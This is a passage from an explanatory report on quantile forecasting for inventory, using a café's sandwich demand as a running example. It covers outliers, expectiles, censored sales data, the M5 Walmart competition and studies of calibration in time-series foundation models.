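| 0.8 quantile | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 0.95 quantile | 2.11 | 3.08 |
| 0.99 quantile | 3.73 | 7.04 |

The median is slightly less precise than the mean for bell-curve data but more precise for long-tailed data. This fits the finding of He et al. (1990), in *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and Their Breakdown Points*, that least squares does well under strictly bell-shaped errors and extremely poorly under heavy-tailed ones. But long tails nearly double the standard error of the 0.99 quantile.

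With a factor of 3.73, an estimate of the 0.99 quantile from 400 days of records is only about as precise as an estimate of the mean from 29 days. Online grocers, which target 97% to 99%, therefore use some of the least reliable estimates.

Even very large samples may not give precise estimates. Prendergast and Staudte drew samples of 10,000 simulated incomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and estimated the ratio of the 0.9 quantile to the 0.1 quantile. The true ratio was about 40, and their 95% confidence intervals were 5.9 wide on average.

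### Leaning high with squared error

The café could also bias its prediction upward by keeping the squared error and weighting it by τ when demand is above the prediction and by 1 − τ when it is below. The result is called an *expectile*. *Retire* (2022) explains the word as a blend of "expectation" and "quantile". The 0.5 expectile is the mean.

The 0.8 expectile of sandwich demand is 33.8. The total shortfall below it is four times the total excess above it, so weights of 0.2 and 0.8 balance the two. If one day's demand is recorded as 800 instead of 80, the 0.8 expectile rises to 157.4. The weights change how much each side counts, but a single day's influence still grows with its distance from the expectile.

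Outliers can also raise expectiles at low levels. The 0.2 expectile rises from 19.5 to 31.5, while the 0.2 quantile stays at 15. Similarly, in *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022), changing the tail of a distribution raised every expectile but left the lower quantiles unchanged. A more basic limitation is that an expectile exists only if the distribution has a finite mean (*Expectile Asymptotics*, 2015).

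In return, expectiles are quicker to compute and make fuller use of the data, because the size of every error counts, as *An efficient hybrid approach of quantile and expectile regression* (2025) explains. The paper also discusses a compromise that raises the error to the power 1.5, between the 1 of quantile regression and the 2 of expectile regression. A day's pull then grows with the square root of its distance from the prediction. If the prediction is 25 and someone types 800 instead of 80, the day's pull becomes 3.8 times as strong, compared with 14 times under squared error.

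For stocking decisions, though, the 0.8 expectile is the best order when costs grow with the square of the error. The cheap sandwich's costs don't grow that way, so its best order is 30, even if an expectile model recommends a different number.

### Errors in the inputs

Everything so far concerns errors in the outcome, but a wrong input can also distort quantile regression badly. The push on the slope of a fitted line is the capped push multiplied by the input, so an enormous input can have a huge effect on the slope despite the cap.

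Suppose the café has ten days of iced-coffee sales. On nine of them, at 16, 18, 20 and so on up to 32 degrees Celsius, demand was exactly 10 cups plus one cup per degree. The tenth day was also at 30 degrees, with demand for 40 cups. If someone enters that demand as 400, the median line doesn't change. If someone instead enters the temperature in Fahrenheit, as 86, the line's slope falls from 1 cup per degree to about 0.1, and its forecast for a day of 32 degrees falls from 42 cups to 35.

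The correct line predicts 96 cups at 86 degrees, so its error on the false day is 56 cups. The flat line has errors on most of the other days, but they add up to only 36 cups. The method therefore produces the flat line, which fits the false day better but makes eight good predictions worse.

Puerto and Torrejon (2024), in *A fresh view on Least Quantile of Squares Regression*, describe this as a general weakness of quantile regression. Fox and Weisberg simulated 100 good points along a rising line and added a cluster of bad points with high inputs and low outcomes. Median regression coped reasonably well with 20 or 30 bad points, but did no better than least squares with 75 or 100.

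One alternative is *least median of squares*, which picks the line with the smallest median error and so ignores the worst errors. It would recover the correct iced-coffee line, but finding that line is computationally hard, and Puerto and Torrejon needed a special procedure to handle up to 10,000 points. The line also describes the bulk of the days, so it can't replace a 0.8 quantile. Decision trees are less exposed to such outliers because they only check whether the temperature is above some threshold, so they treat 86 degrees like any other hot day.

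### A mistake or a market day?

Resistance to outliers is an advantage only if the outliers are mistakes. Consider a product that sells 5 units on 40% of days and nothing on the others. Its mean daily demand is 2 units and its median is 0. A model trained on absolute error will forecast zero every day, and a shop that stocks to that forecast will never sell any. The median ignores the sales because they happen on fewer than half the days, and it ignores occasional typing errors for the same reason.

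The median order of zero is best if a missed sale and a leftover cost the same, but at a critical ratio of 0.8 the best order is 5. It is a mistake to choose the median for its robustness when the costs make a different quantile optimal.

When the quantile level is right and costs are proportional to the error, it is correct to ignore the size of a surge. Even if the café really did have a day with 800 requests, making 30 of the cheap sandwiches each morning would still be best, because the thirty-first would go in the bin on 85% of days. The surge would matter for other decisions. Turning away 720 more customers on one day in twenty would add $144 to the average daily cost, which would justify finding out what happened and preparing for it. The mean of 61 would also be the right basis for a budget.

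At extreme quantile levels, the order depends on whether the outlier is real. Suppose the café sells an item with the same demand pattern as the sandwich, but loses $9.70 on each missed sale and 30 cents on each leftover, so the critical ratio is 0.97. With the correct figure of 80 in the record, the best order is 80, at a cost of $16.50 a day. If the false 800 stays in, the café makes 800 and the cost is $232.50 a day. If someone deletes that day because the figure looks strange, the 0.97 quantile falls to 40 and the cost is $24.50 a day.

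Deleting the day costs the café much less than leaving the error in, but the effect is harder to notice. Any owner would question an order for 800, but an order for 40 looks sensible, so the café would keep turning people away on its busiest days.

### Remedies and their costs

**Cleaning the data.** The best remedy is to check a suspicious figure against another record, such as the day's receipts, and correct it if it is wrong. This takes time, and *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a cleaning step may not be possible for today's large datasets. Automatic rules are quick, but they can't tell an error from a correct figure that is unusual because it was a market day.

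*Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Han, Kobayashi and Sugasawa, 2026) includes one such rule, which discards any observation farther from the median than the logarithm of the sample size times a robust measure of spread. For the café's twenty days, the limit would be about 22 sandwiches from the median, so the rule would remove the busiest day whether its sales were recorded as 800 or correctly as 80. If the street market explains the surge, adding the market's dates as an input is better than any such rule.

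**Huber-type losses.** The *Huber loss* behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones, so a day's pull on the estimate grows with its distance from the estimate up to a threshold, then stays constant. Fox and Weisberg explain that the usual threshold, 1.345 standard deviations, gives 95% of the efficiency of least squares when errors follow a bell curve. That figure doesn't cover skewed demand. With a threshold of 10 sandwiches, the Huber estimate for the café is 22, and it stays at 22 if the record shows 800. But this estimate is neither the mean nor the median, and it is too low for a budget.

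*Sparse Quantile Huber Regression for Efficient and Robust Estimation* (2014) uses a similar loss for other quantile levels, a pinball loss with a rounded corner, which is easier to optimise. The slopes on either side are still τ and 1 − τ, so an extreme quantile tolerates no more false days than it does with the ordinary pinball loss.

**Methods that discount outliers.** A model can give very distant observations almost no influence. Han and colleagues built one by assuming that errors have extremely heavy tails. They tested it on simulated data in which 10% of the outcomes were false and very high, the largest share an ordinary 0.9 quantile can withstand.

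Their method resisted the outliers, but its estimates of the outer quantiles were too close to the centre. The true 0.9 quantile was 0.82 above the centre, and the method's estimate was about 0.17 too low, so only about 86% of genuine outcomes fell below the estimate. The 0.1 quantile was about 0.17 too high, while the median was nearly right. A shop that stocked to the 0.9 quantile forecast would run out more often than it planned.

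Removing the outliers and then re-estimating the line's level from the remaining data greatly reduced this bias when the outliers were extreme. The removal step uses the kind of rule that would have thrown out the café's market day. The protection also has a drawback on clean data, where a less robust competing method gave better intervals at every level tested.

**Tail models.** The remaining option is to extend the distribution with an assumed curve, as Meyer and colleagues did beyond the quantile levels they trained on. For the café, an exponential curve through the 0.75 and 0.95 quantiles, 25 and 40, puts the 0.97 quantile at about 45. A single false 800 doesn't change this estimate, because it moves neither quantile. The curve is also smoother than a record in which one day determines the whole upper tail.

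But the real 80 can't affect it either, and 45 is far too low if the market comes back every month. Chernozhukov (2000) developed methods for judging how uncertain such extreme quantiles are, given that tail events are rare, and applied them to very low birthweights, among other things. These methods can help a shop see how little it can learn about the tail from its data. They can't determine whether a single extreme day was a mistake, which usually takes someone who was there or a second record of the same day.

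## Do quantile forecasts lower the cost of stocking decisions?

In the café example, ordering the right quantile instead of the mean saved 5% on the cheap sandwich and 47% on the salmon one, assuming the café knows its demand distribution. A real shop can only estimate that distribution, so the evidence has to come from studies in which researchers use a rule or a computer program to turn competing forecasts into orders, then add up the cost.

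Whether quantile forecasts lower costs depends largely on the method they are compared with. Ye and colleagues describe the traditional method as a single forecast combined with its past errors, so a mean alone is an unrealistically weak baseline. Suppose half of the café's days are quiet, with demand for 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 cheap sandwiches, and the other half are market days, with demand for 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80. The five outcomes for each kind of day are equally likely. As before, a missed sale costs $4 and a leftover costs $1.

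| Ordering rule | Quiet day | Market day | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 10 | 60 | $16.50 |
| The mean plus the 0.8 quantile of past errors, in sandwiches | 12 | 62 | $15.00 |
| The mean plus the 0.8 quantile of past errors, in per cent | 12 | 70 | $11.00 |
| The 0.8 quantile for each kind of day | 11 | 70 | $11.00 |

Quantile forecasts cut the cost by a third compared with using the mean alone, but save nothing compared with a margin based on percentage errors. They would save more if the spread changed in ways a fixed percentage couldn't capture, for example if rain made market days less predictable without changing the average.

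### The M5 Uncertainty competition

The M5 Uncertainty competition ran on the data-science site Kaggle from March to June 2020. Entrants forecast nine quantiles, at levels from 0.005 to 0.995, for 42,840 series of Walmart sales (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). They had more than five years of daily records and forecast 28 days ahead. Most of the series (30,490) were sales of one product in one store. The rest were totals by product, department, store and state, up to a single total for all sales.

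The organisers scored entries by pinball loss, divided by each series' average day-to-day change in sales and weighted by its recent revenue. Pinball loss is proportional to newsvendor cost, so the score is roughly an average cost over nine cost ratios, which range from a missed sale costing 199 times as much as a leftover to the reverse. The match with cost is loose because of the scaling and because some leftovers, such as cereal, can be sold later.

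The winning team scored 0.154 and the runner-up 0.159, according to de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021) in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*. Their own entry came sixth of 909 with 0.162 and was the best for single products in single stores. One of the strongest benchmarks was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past sales that gives recent days the most weight. It scored about 0.206, calculated from the percentages they report. The winner's score was about a quarter lower than that, but only 5% lower than the sixth-place score.

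The organisers turned the exponential smoothing forecasts into quantiles by adding a bell-curve spread, so the benchmark is a version of the mean-plus-errors method, with a simpler mean forecast than the leading entries used. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objected that a bell curve does not suit sales of single products, which are small whole numbers and often zero. If a product sells 1.2 units a day on average with a standard deviation of 1.1, the bell curve puts its 0.025 quantile at about −1.

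Kolassa reran the comparison with six benchmarks designed for count data. The best one took its quantiles from each series' past sales on the same weekday. The next table compares it with de Rezende and colleagues' entry and with exponential smoothing. Lower scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Series | Number of series | de Rezende and colleagues | Exponential smoothing with a bell curve | Past sales on the same weekday |
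|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| One store | 10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| One department in one store | 70 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| One product, all stores | 3,049 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| One product in one store | 30,490 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The gaps are largest for the totals and much smaller for single products, the series that matter for restocking a shelf. For one product in one store, a lookup in old sales records scored less than 20% worse than the best entry in the world's main retail forecasting contest. Kolassa concluded that the contest's results hold even against count-based benchmarks, which forecast sales in whole numbers. He was surprised that ARIMA, another classical method with a bell-curve spread, beat them on single products, and suggested that following recent changes in sales may matter more than having the right kind of distribution.

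The overall score is a poor measure of how useful a forecast is to a grocer that aims to have 97% to 99% of its products in stock. Each of the twelve levels of aggregation counts equally, so the single series for total sales has as much influence as all 30,490 product-store series combined. Doubling the loss at both the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles would make de Rezende and colleagues' score only about 5% worse. Their entry did beat exponential smoothing by more at those quantiles (24% and 29%) than at the median (17%), which fits the idea that assuming a bell curve does the most harm in the upper tail.

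Several strong entries did not come from models trained to predict quantiles. In *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, Nasios and Vogklis (2023) describe a prize-winning entry that multiplied a point forecast by fixed factors. Its 0.975 quantile was 1.078 times the forecast for total sales and 3.548 times the forecast for a single product in a single store. They chose the factors to minimise pinball loss on 28 days of past data.

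For single products in single stores, the scaled forecasts weren't enough on their own and got a weight of only 20%. Quantiles of the product's own past daily sales got 70%, and weekly sales got the remaining 10%. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) also started from point forecasts, and it modeled the spread around them with a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts that needs only the mean. For single products in single stores, its results would have ranked among the top 50 entries.

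*Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that most of the leading entries in M5 used gradient-boosted trees. Ziel (2021) argues in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that the loss functions in the popular versions of these methods do not suit Walmart's data. About 68% of the daily sales figures for single products are zero, and the variance is well above the mean. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so it should be too narrow for such data. Yet *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* reports worse results for single products in single stores with the negative binomial, a wider distribution. De Rezende and colleagues came first at that level using the negative binomial, so the competition didn't settle which distribution is best.

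Luck also affected the rankings. Ma and Fildes studied the sister competition for point forecasts and found that the top entries did not keep their lead in other test periods. Nasios and Vogklis found afterwards that they would have won that competition if they had multiplied all their point forecasts by 0.97.

### From forecast scores to stock

A lower pinball loss reduces the cost of stocking a product that spoils overnight, but most of Walmart's products stay on the shelf until someone buys them. For those products, researchers simulate a shop that periodically reviews its stock and orders enough to reach a target level, which they set using the quantile forecasts.

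*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) used the M5 data to measure the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Forecast accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, as they usually do for a grocer, the most accurate forecasting method was not necessarily the best for the shop, especially for products that sell only occasionally and for shops that reorder often and get quick deliveries. A plausible reason is that when spare stock costs almost nothing to keep, a method that tends to forecast too high does well whatever its accuracy score.

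*Product sales probabilistic forecasting* also used the M5 data and found that simple methods based on past sales led to better inventory results than more sophisticated ones. It recommends different methods for different quantiles and different kinds of product.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), by contrast, found that two kinds of neural network cut costs significantly and met more of the demand than statistical methods did. It tested seven forecasting methods in simulated newsvendor systems with either one stocking point or two linked ones. These studies compare forecasting methods with one another, so a neural network's advantage may come from a better estimate of average demand rather than from better quantiles.

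Kolassa doubts that small gains in forecast accuracy change what a shop orders, because suppliers deliver in packs. Suppose a shop sells three units a week, has none left, and can order only in packs of eight. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but the shop orders one pack either way. A European retailer that Kolassa works with can order only 168 of 929 products singly, and 381 come in cartons of twelve.

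Kolassa then checked how large the 0.975 quantiles in the M5 data were. Depending on the benchmark, between 88% and 97% of them were twelve units or fewer, so one carton would be enough. The M5 organisers had cited studies in which small improvements in accuracy led to much lower stocks. Kolassa replied that one of these studies covered the monthly sales of a whole pharmaceutical company and another covered aircraft spare parts.

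The exception to this argument is promotions, when sales can be many times larger than a pack and a good forecast matters. Walmart relies on permanently low prices and runs few promotions, so its data can't show how much quantile forecasts would help a retailer that discounts something every week.

A retailer also has to choose a method from test results, which depend on whether the test uses total sales or individual series. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested the forecasting rule that their own company uses, which takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. The rule ranked second of 19 methods for the company's total revenue but 23rd of 25 for individual customers. When they repeated the test on the M5 data, a similar rule ranked first for total sales and last for individual series. A retailer that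 chose its method by accuracy on company-wide sales could therefore give its stores the least accurate method tested.

They also ranked the methods by the quality of their prediction intervals instead of their point forecasts. For customers who buy irregularly, the two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. So the method with the best mean forecast may not be the best one for setting a safety margin. Margins built from past errors also failed most often on the products with the most erratic sales.

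### Newsvendor studies on real sales

*A data-driven newsvendor problem* (Huber, Müller and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a fair comparison. It used sales data from a large German bakery chain, whose products go stale quickly enough for the newsvendor formula to apply. It separated the gain due to better demand forecasts from the gain due to other changes, such as dropping the assumption of a particular demand distribution or training a model directly on the order.

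Machine learning did substantially better than traditional methods when there was enough data, and the better forecasts accounted for more of the benefit than the other changes did. This suggests that a shop with a poor forecast should improve it before working on how to produce its quantiles. Pury notes a drawback of such methods, which is that forecasting even one product requires training on the records of all products.

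Pury's own November 2025 study used records from MercadoLibre, the largest online marketplace in Latin America. For about 495,000 products, it estimated the distribution of daily demand from one month's sales, then predicted which day of the next month a given stock would run out. The score is zero for a perfect forecast and rises as the predicted probabilities move away from the day the stock ran out.

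Pury calculated how a forecaster with no information would score if stockouts were spread evenly over a 31-day month. Naming one day at random would score 10.3 on average, always naming the middle of the month would score 7.8, and giving every day the same probability would score 5.2. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who doesn't know the date does much better by spreading the probability evenly than by naming a single day.

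On the real data, assuming Poisson demand scored 5.3, no better than giving every day the same probability. Using the frequencies from the previous month's sales scored 4.9. Choosing among three count distributions, according to whether a product's variance was above, below or equal to its mean, scored 4.8. The winner of MercadoLibre's own forecasting contest had scored 3.7, with twice as much history and more information about the products. Pury's study tested only the probabilities and placed no orders, so it did not measure any difference in cost.

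### Sales are not demand

The comparisons so far use recorded sales as the measure of demand, but sales records leave out customers who found the shelf empty. Statisticians call such demand *censored* because only part of it is recorded. The public M5 data do not mark the days on which a product sold out, so some of the many zeros may be due to empty shelves.

Ye and colleagues had better records from two of Meituan's grocery platforms, but roughly a quarter of the records on each did not show ordinary demand. On Maicai, an online supermarket, 18.5% of 18 million records were from products that sold out, and another 6.3% were from promotions that temporarily raised sales. On Youxuan, where neighbours order as a group, the shares were 19.8% and 3.6%.

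Suppose the café made only 24 of the cheap sandwiches on twenty mornings and plenty on twenty others, and demand followed the usual pattern on both sets of days. It sold out on nine of the days with 24. The true 0.8 quantile of demand is 30. If the owner treats all forty sales figures as demand, the estimate is 25. If the owner drops the nine sell-out days, the estimate is still 25, because those were busy days and the remaining figures understate demand.

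The error can grow with each recalculation. If the café then makes 25 every morning, its recorded sales will never exceed 25, and an owner who ignores the sell-out days will next calculate a 0.8 quantile of 20.

### Reweighting the pinball loss

Ye and colleagues train their network with a pinball loss that splits the weight of each sold-out day between the sales the shop recorded and the demand it missed. The method extends an estimator by the statistician Portnoy.

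1. The network predicts the quantiles of demand for that day at a series of evenly spaced levels.
2. The program finds the level at which the quantity sold falls among these predictions. In the café's case, the chance that demand is 24 or less is 0.55, so the level is 0.55.
3. If the program is training a quantile below that level, it uses the ordinary pinball loss. Demand was certainly above such a prediction, so the day should push it up.
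4. If the program is training a quantile τ above that level, it splits the day in two. A share of (τ − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) counts as a day with demand of 24, and the rest counts as a day with some enormous demand.
5. The program adjusts the network to lower this loss, then goes back to the first step and recalculates the shares, until they stop changing.

The share in the fourth step is the probability that demand was below the τ quantile, given that it was above 24. For τ = 0.8, it is 0.25 / 0.45, or five ninths. The café's nine sell-out days therefore count as five days with demand of 24 and four days with enormous demand. Of the forty days, 31 (77.5%) now have demand of 25 or less and 33 (82.5%) have demand of 30 or less, so the 0.8 quantile is 30, as it should be.

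The size of the "enormous" demand doesn't matter, because the pinball loss pushes equally hard whatever the distance.

For promotions, the method works in the opposite direction. Sales during a promotion are at least as high as ordinary demand, so the method splits the day's training weight between the sales figure and a very low demand. If the café sold 40 sandwiches in a promotion, and 40 is the 0.95 quantile of ordinary demand, then (0.95 − 0.8) / 0.95, or about 16% of the weight, goes to 40 when training the 0.8 quantile. This estimates demand without the promotion, so a shop planning its next promotion needs a different forecast.

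Ye and colleagues prove that the true quantile has the lowest expected loss if the shares are correct. But the shares come from the network's own predictions, which are wrong at the start of training and may stay somewhat wrong. The proof also assumes that, for given inputs, whether a product sells out depends only on how much the shop stocked and not on anything else related to demand. This assumption fails if a manager stocks more because of a street party that isn't in the model's inputs.

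Their proof also shows a limit on any such method. When the true quantile is above the quantity in stock, every prediction above that quantity has the same expected loss. If the café had made 24 sandwiches every morning for a year, the reweighted loss could show that the 0.8 quantile is at least 24, but it couldn't distinguish 30 from 300. The café found the right answer only because it had plenty of sandwiches on half of the days. To learn its 0.8 quantile, a shop has to stock more than that on some days or use data from similar products that didn't sell out.

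On artificial data with known demand, the reweighted loss had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.086, compared with 0.092 for the next best method and 0.093 for dropping the censored records. The gain was modest, even in a test built around censoring.

### The Meituan simulation and online test

Ye and colleagues then simulated stocking 200 products, each with its own randomly drawn costs of running out and of overstocking. They used a program to choose one predicted quantile for each product so as to maximise the expected result within a limit on total stock, like the limit set by the café's fridge. They varied this limit from the expected total demand to 40% above it.

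At every level of surplus stock, measured as a share of sales, the reweighted method had the fewest products sell out completely. With a surplus of 25% of sales, for example, 23% of its products sold out, compared with 25% for the next best method, a difference of about four products out of 200.

All the competing methods in this simulation also predicted quantiles or whole distributions, and they differed in how they handled censored records. The simulation is therefore evidence about how to handle censoring, but it can't show whether quantiles led to better orders than a mean with a safety margin.

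Ye and colleagues tested the method online in Meituan's warehouses. They randomly assigned products to the new method or the existing algorithm, and recorded surplus stock and sell-outs for seven days. For the same share of products sold out, the new method left 8% less surplus stock.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a simulation, because it compares real orders for real customers under the same conditions. The size of the effect is less certain, because Ye and colleagues do not give a margin of error or the number of products with the result, and a single week can't include many holidays or changes of season. An 8% cut in surplus stock would lower it from, say, 10% of sales to 9.2%, which is not the same as an 8% cut in cost.

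Ye and colleagues do not describe the algorithm already in use, which may have predicted an average and added a margin, or predicted quantiles itself. The new method may have differed from it in the network, the input data, the treatment of sell-outs or other ways, and any of these differences could have produced the 8%. To isolate the value of quantiles, Meituan would have to use the same network and the same correction for sell-outs for both groups of products, then order from the predicted quantiles in one group and from the predicted mean plus a margin based on past errors in the other.

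## When do a model's quantiles deserve trust?

If a model predicts that the 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's sandwich demand is 40, a shop that orders 40 relies on demand being 40 or less on nine out of ten such days. The shop can check this against a long record of forecasts, but not against a single day. Over 1,000 forecasts of a 0.9 quantile, about 900 outcomes should be at or below the predicted value, even if that value changes daily.

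We can check much less about a forecast of the mean. Its errors should average zero, but a forecast of 25 would meet that condition for both the café's sandwich and its wrap, even though sandwich demand varies far more.

### Counting outcomes below a quantile

The count will rarely be exactly 900. If the days are independent, its standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5, so any count from about 880 to 920 is consistent with a perfect forecast. Twenty days are too few for this test, because a supposed 0.9 quantile that really covers only 80% of outcomes would still cover at least 18 of them about one time in five.

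Checking coverage takes more care for products that often sell nothing. If a product sells nothing on 60% of days, its 0.2 quantile is 0, and a correct forecast of that quantile has 60% of outcomes at or below it, not 20%. A fair test is that the share of outcomes strictly below the predicted quantile should be no more than τ, and the share at or below it should be no less than τ. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* gives the example of solar power, which is always zero at night. A perfect forecast puts every night-time quantile at zero, and each of them then covers 100% of outcomes.

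*Calibration* is agreement between the stated quantile levels and the coverage observed. The usual summary is the average gap over several levels:

calibration error = average over levels τ of |coverage of the predicted τ quantile − τ|

If 16%, 50% and 86% of outcomes fall at or below a model's 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, the gaps are 6, 0 and 4 percentage points, and the calibration error is their average, 3.3 points.

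### Calibration, sharpness and one score for both

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In the previous section's example, half of the café's days were quiet, with demand of 8 to 12, and half were market days, with demand of 40 to 80 in steps of ten. A forecaster who ignores the calendar could issue the same quantiles every morning, computed from all ten outcomes. The 0.8 quantile would always be 60, and demand would be 60 or less on exactly 80% of days. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a café that followed it would throw away about 50 sandwiches on every quiet day.

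The calendar-blind forecaster's predictions lack *sharpness*, which measures how narrow the predicted distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. The range from the 0.2 to the 0.8 quantile is 51 sandwiches wide every day, while a forecaster who knows the calendar can give a range 3 wide on quiet days and 30 wide on market days. Sharpness alone is not enough either, because a forecaster who named a single number with complete certainty would be as sharp as possible and almost always wrong.

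Averaging the pinball loss over many quantile levels rewards both qualities. As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, twice this average approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) mentioned earlier, which can also be written as

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz, over all values z

Here F is the predicted cumulative distribution, and 1[z ≥ y] is a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome y, which is the curve someone who knew the outcome would predict. The score measures how far apart the two curves are. If a forecaster is certain that demand will be 25 and it turns out to be 40, the curves differ by 1 between 25 and 40, and the score is 15. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it can be used to compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale.

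| Forecast | Calibrated | Average width, 0.2 to 0.8 quantile | Average CRPS | Daily cost of ordering its 0.8 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same distribution every day | Yes | 51 | 14.7 | $40.00 |
| The mean for each kind of day, with complete certainty | No | 0 | 6.6 | $16.50 |
| The right distribution for each kind of day | Yes | 16.5 | 4.4 | $11.00 |

The score is lowest for the best forecast, and forecasters cannot expect to lower it by reporting quantiles they don't believe. But it ranks the overconfident forecaster well ahead of the calibrated one who ignores the calendar. A café would rank them the same way, because its costs follow the same order.

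The averaged pinball loss doesn't show whether a 90% quantile covers 90% of outcomes. Adler and colleagues' calibration study *Beyond Accuracy*, which shares its title with an inventory study in the previous section, gives an example from glucose readings. The averaged loss closely followed the accuracy of the median forecast, and it made the classical method ARIMA look like the best calibrated when another method was better. The averaged loss is still the better measure for comparing models as a basis for orders, but checking a 90% service level requires counting how many outcomes fall at or below the forecast.

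### Errors that cancel between busy and quiet days

A model's quantile forecasts can cover the right share of outcomes over all days but the wrong share on each kind of day. Every forecast of the 0.8 quantile in the next table covers 80% of outcomes overall.

| Forecast of the 0.8 quantile | Quiet days | Market days | Coverage on quiet days | Coverage on market days | Coverage overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
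| Same every day | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Too extreme | 10 | 80 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Right for each kind of day | 11 | 70 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A shop that stocks by the first forecast runs out on two in five market days, when it could sell the most. If it stocks by the second, it runs out on two in five quiet days and never on market days. Following the second forecast costs only $11.50 a day instead of $11.00, because it is just one sandwich too low on quiet days. An overall coverage of 80% can therefore come with almost no loss or a loss of $29 a day.

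The best protection is to count how many outcomes fall at or below the quantile separately for each group of days that matters to the shop, such as market days, Saturdays or promotions. A general-purpose test can't be designed around one shop's groups, so *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* groups forecasts by their predicted values. On days when the model puts the 0.8 quantile near 70, about 80% of outcomes should be 70 or less. This test would detect the forecast that is too extreme, but not the one that is the same every day, because identical predictions all fall into a single group.

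### Fourteen forecasting models on 55 datasets

The same November 2026 study applied these tests to 14 time-series foundation models, using 55 dataset configurations from the GIFT-Eval benchmark and the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. It measured calibration error in three ways. The first pools all forecasts. The second measures the error separately for each step ahead, such as one hour or ten hours, and then averages the results. The third also groups the forecasts at each step by predicted value.

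| Model | All forecasts pooled | By step ahead | By step and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 (large) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos, original (base) | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The figures are in percentage points. They can only rise from left to right, because pooling lets errors in opposite directions offset each other. Sundial did worst on all three measures. Its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes, so a planner using them would see outcomes outside the range three times as often as expected.

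Part of the last column is noise, because sorting forecasts into groups always produces some differences by chance. The study estimated this noise by shuffling the data. For TiRex, subtracting the noise reduced the extra error from grouping by predicted value from about 3.7 points to 1.7. The remaining extra error was still larger than chance could explain in 65% of the model-dataset combinations that the study could test.

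The forecasts in the study's detailed cases were also typically too extreme, like the second row of the café's table. When a small version of Moirai predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. When a small version of the original Chronos predicted congested traffic, 29% of recorded speeds were above its 0.9 quantile. A shop with a model like this would throw away too much when the forecast is high and run out too often when the forecast is low.

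Errors can also cancel between hours of the day. On hourly traffic speeds, the small Moirai model's coverage was off by only 0.8 points when pooled across hours, but by as much as 38 points for some hours. A café that used such a model to decide how many sandwiches to have ready at noon would face the noon error, and an opposite error at another hour would not help.

### Earlier and newer results

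Adler and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier. They tested five foundation models on six datasets, including Walmart sales, product reviews, crime reports and heart rates. The models' calibration errors were close to or below 5 points on every dataset except monthly patent counts, and their ranges were not consistently too wide or too narrow. Two older methods, ARIMA and a neural network called N-BEATS, were less well calibrated, and their ranges were consistently too wide.

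The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Adler and colleagues pooled their forecasts, and the November study's pooled errors for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, which both studies tested, are also about 5 points. The earlier study's five models all predict quantiles directly, so it did not include Sundial or the original Chronos, which did worst in the later study. The studies mainly disagree about whether a small pooled error is enough to call a model well calibrated, and it isn't enough for a shop that orders for particular days.

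Adler and colleagues did find that models are overconfident in long forecasts they build block by block from their own predictions, and more so when the blocks are shorter. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found extreme cases in vehicle counts at a road junction. Ten seconds ahead, the 80% intervals of TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated. For forecasts covering the next 30 minutes, the reported errors imply that TimesFM's intervals covered about 7% of outcomes and Moirai's about 24%. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the right coverage throughout. The exact percentages mean little because the two hours of data allowed only two 30-minute forecasts under the study's rules, but the contrast between the models is large enough to take seriously.

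Models look better in their developers' own tests, partly because of which quantiles those tests examine. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronos-2* that their model had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons. They compared it only with models that can predict extreme quantiles, and tested intervals of 90%, 95% and 98%. Meyer and colleagues, the developers of t0, tested four models on twelve tasks. Chronos-2's 0.99 quantile covered 98.4% of outcomes, which supports its developers' claim about the tails. But its 80% intervals covered only 74.4%, compared with 78.3% for Toto, 79.4% for TiRex and 79.8% for t0. A grocer aiming for a 99% service level and a café with a critical ratio of 0.8 could therefore reasonably choose different models.

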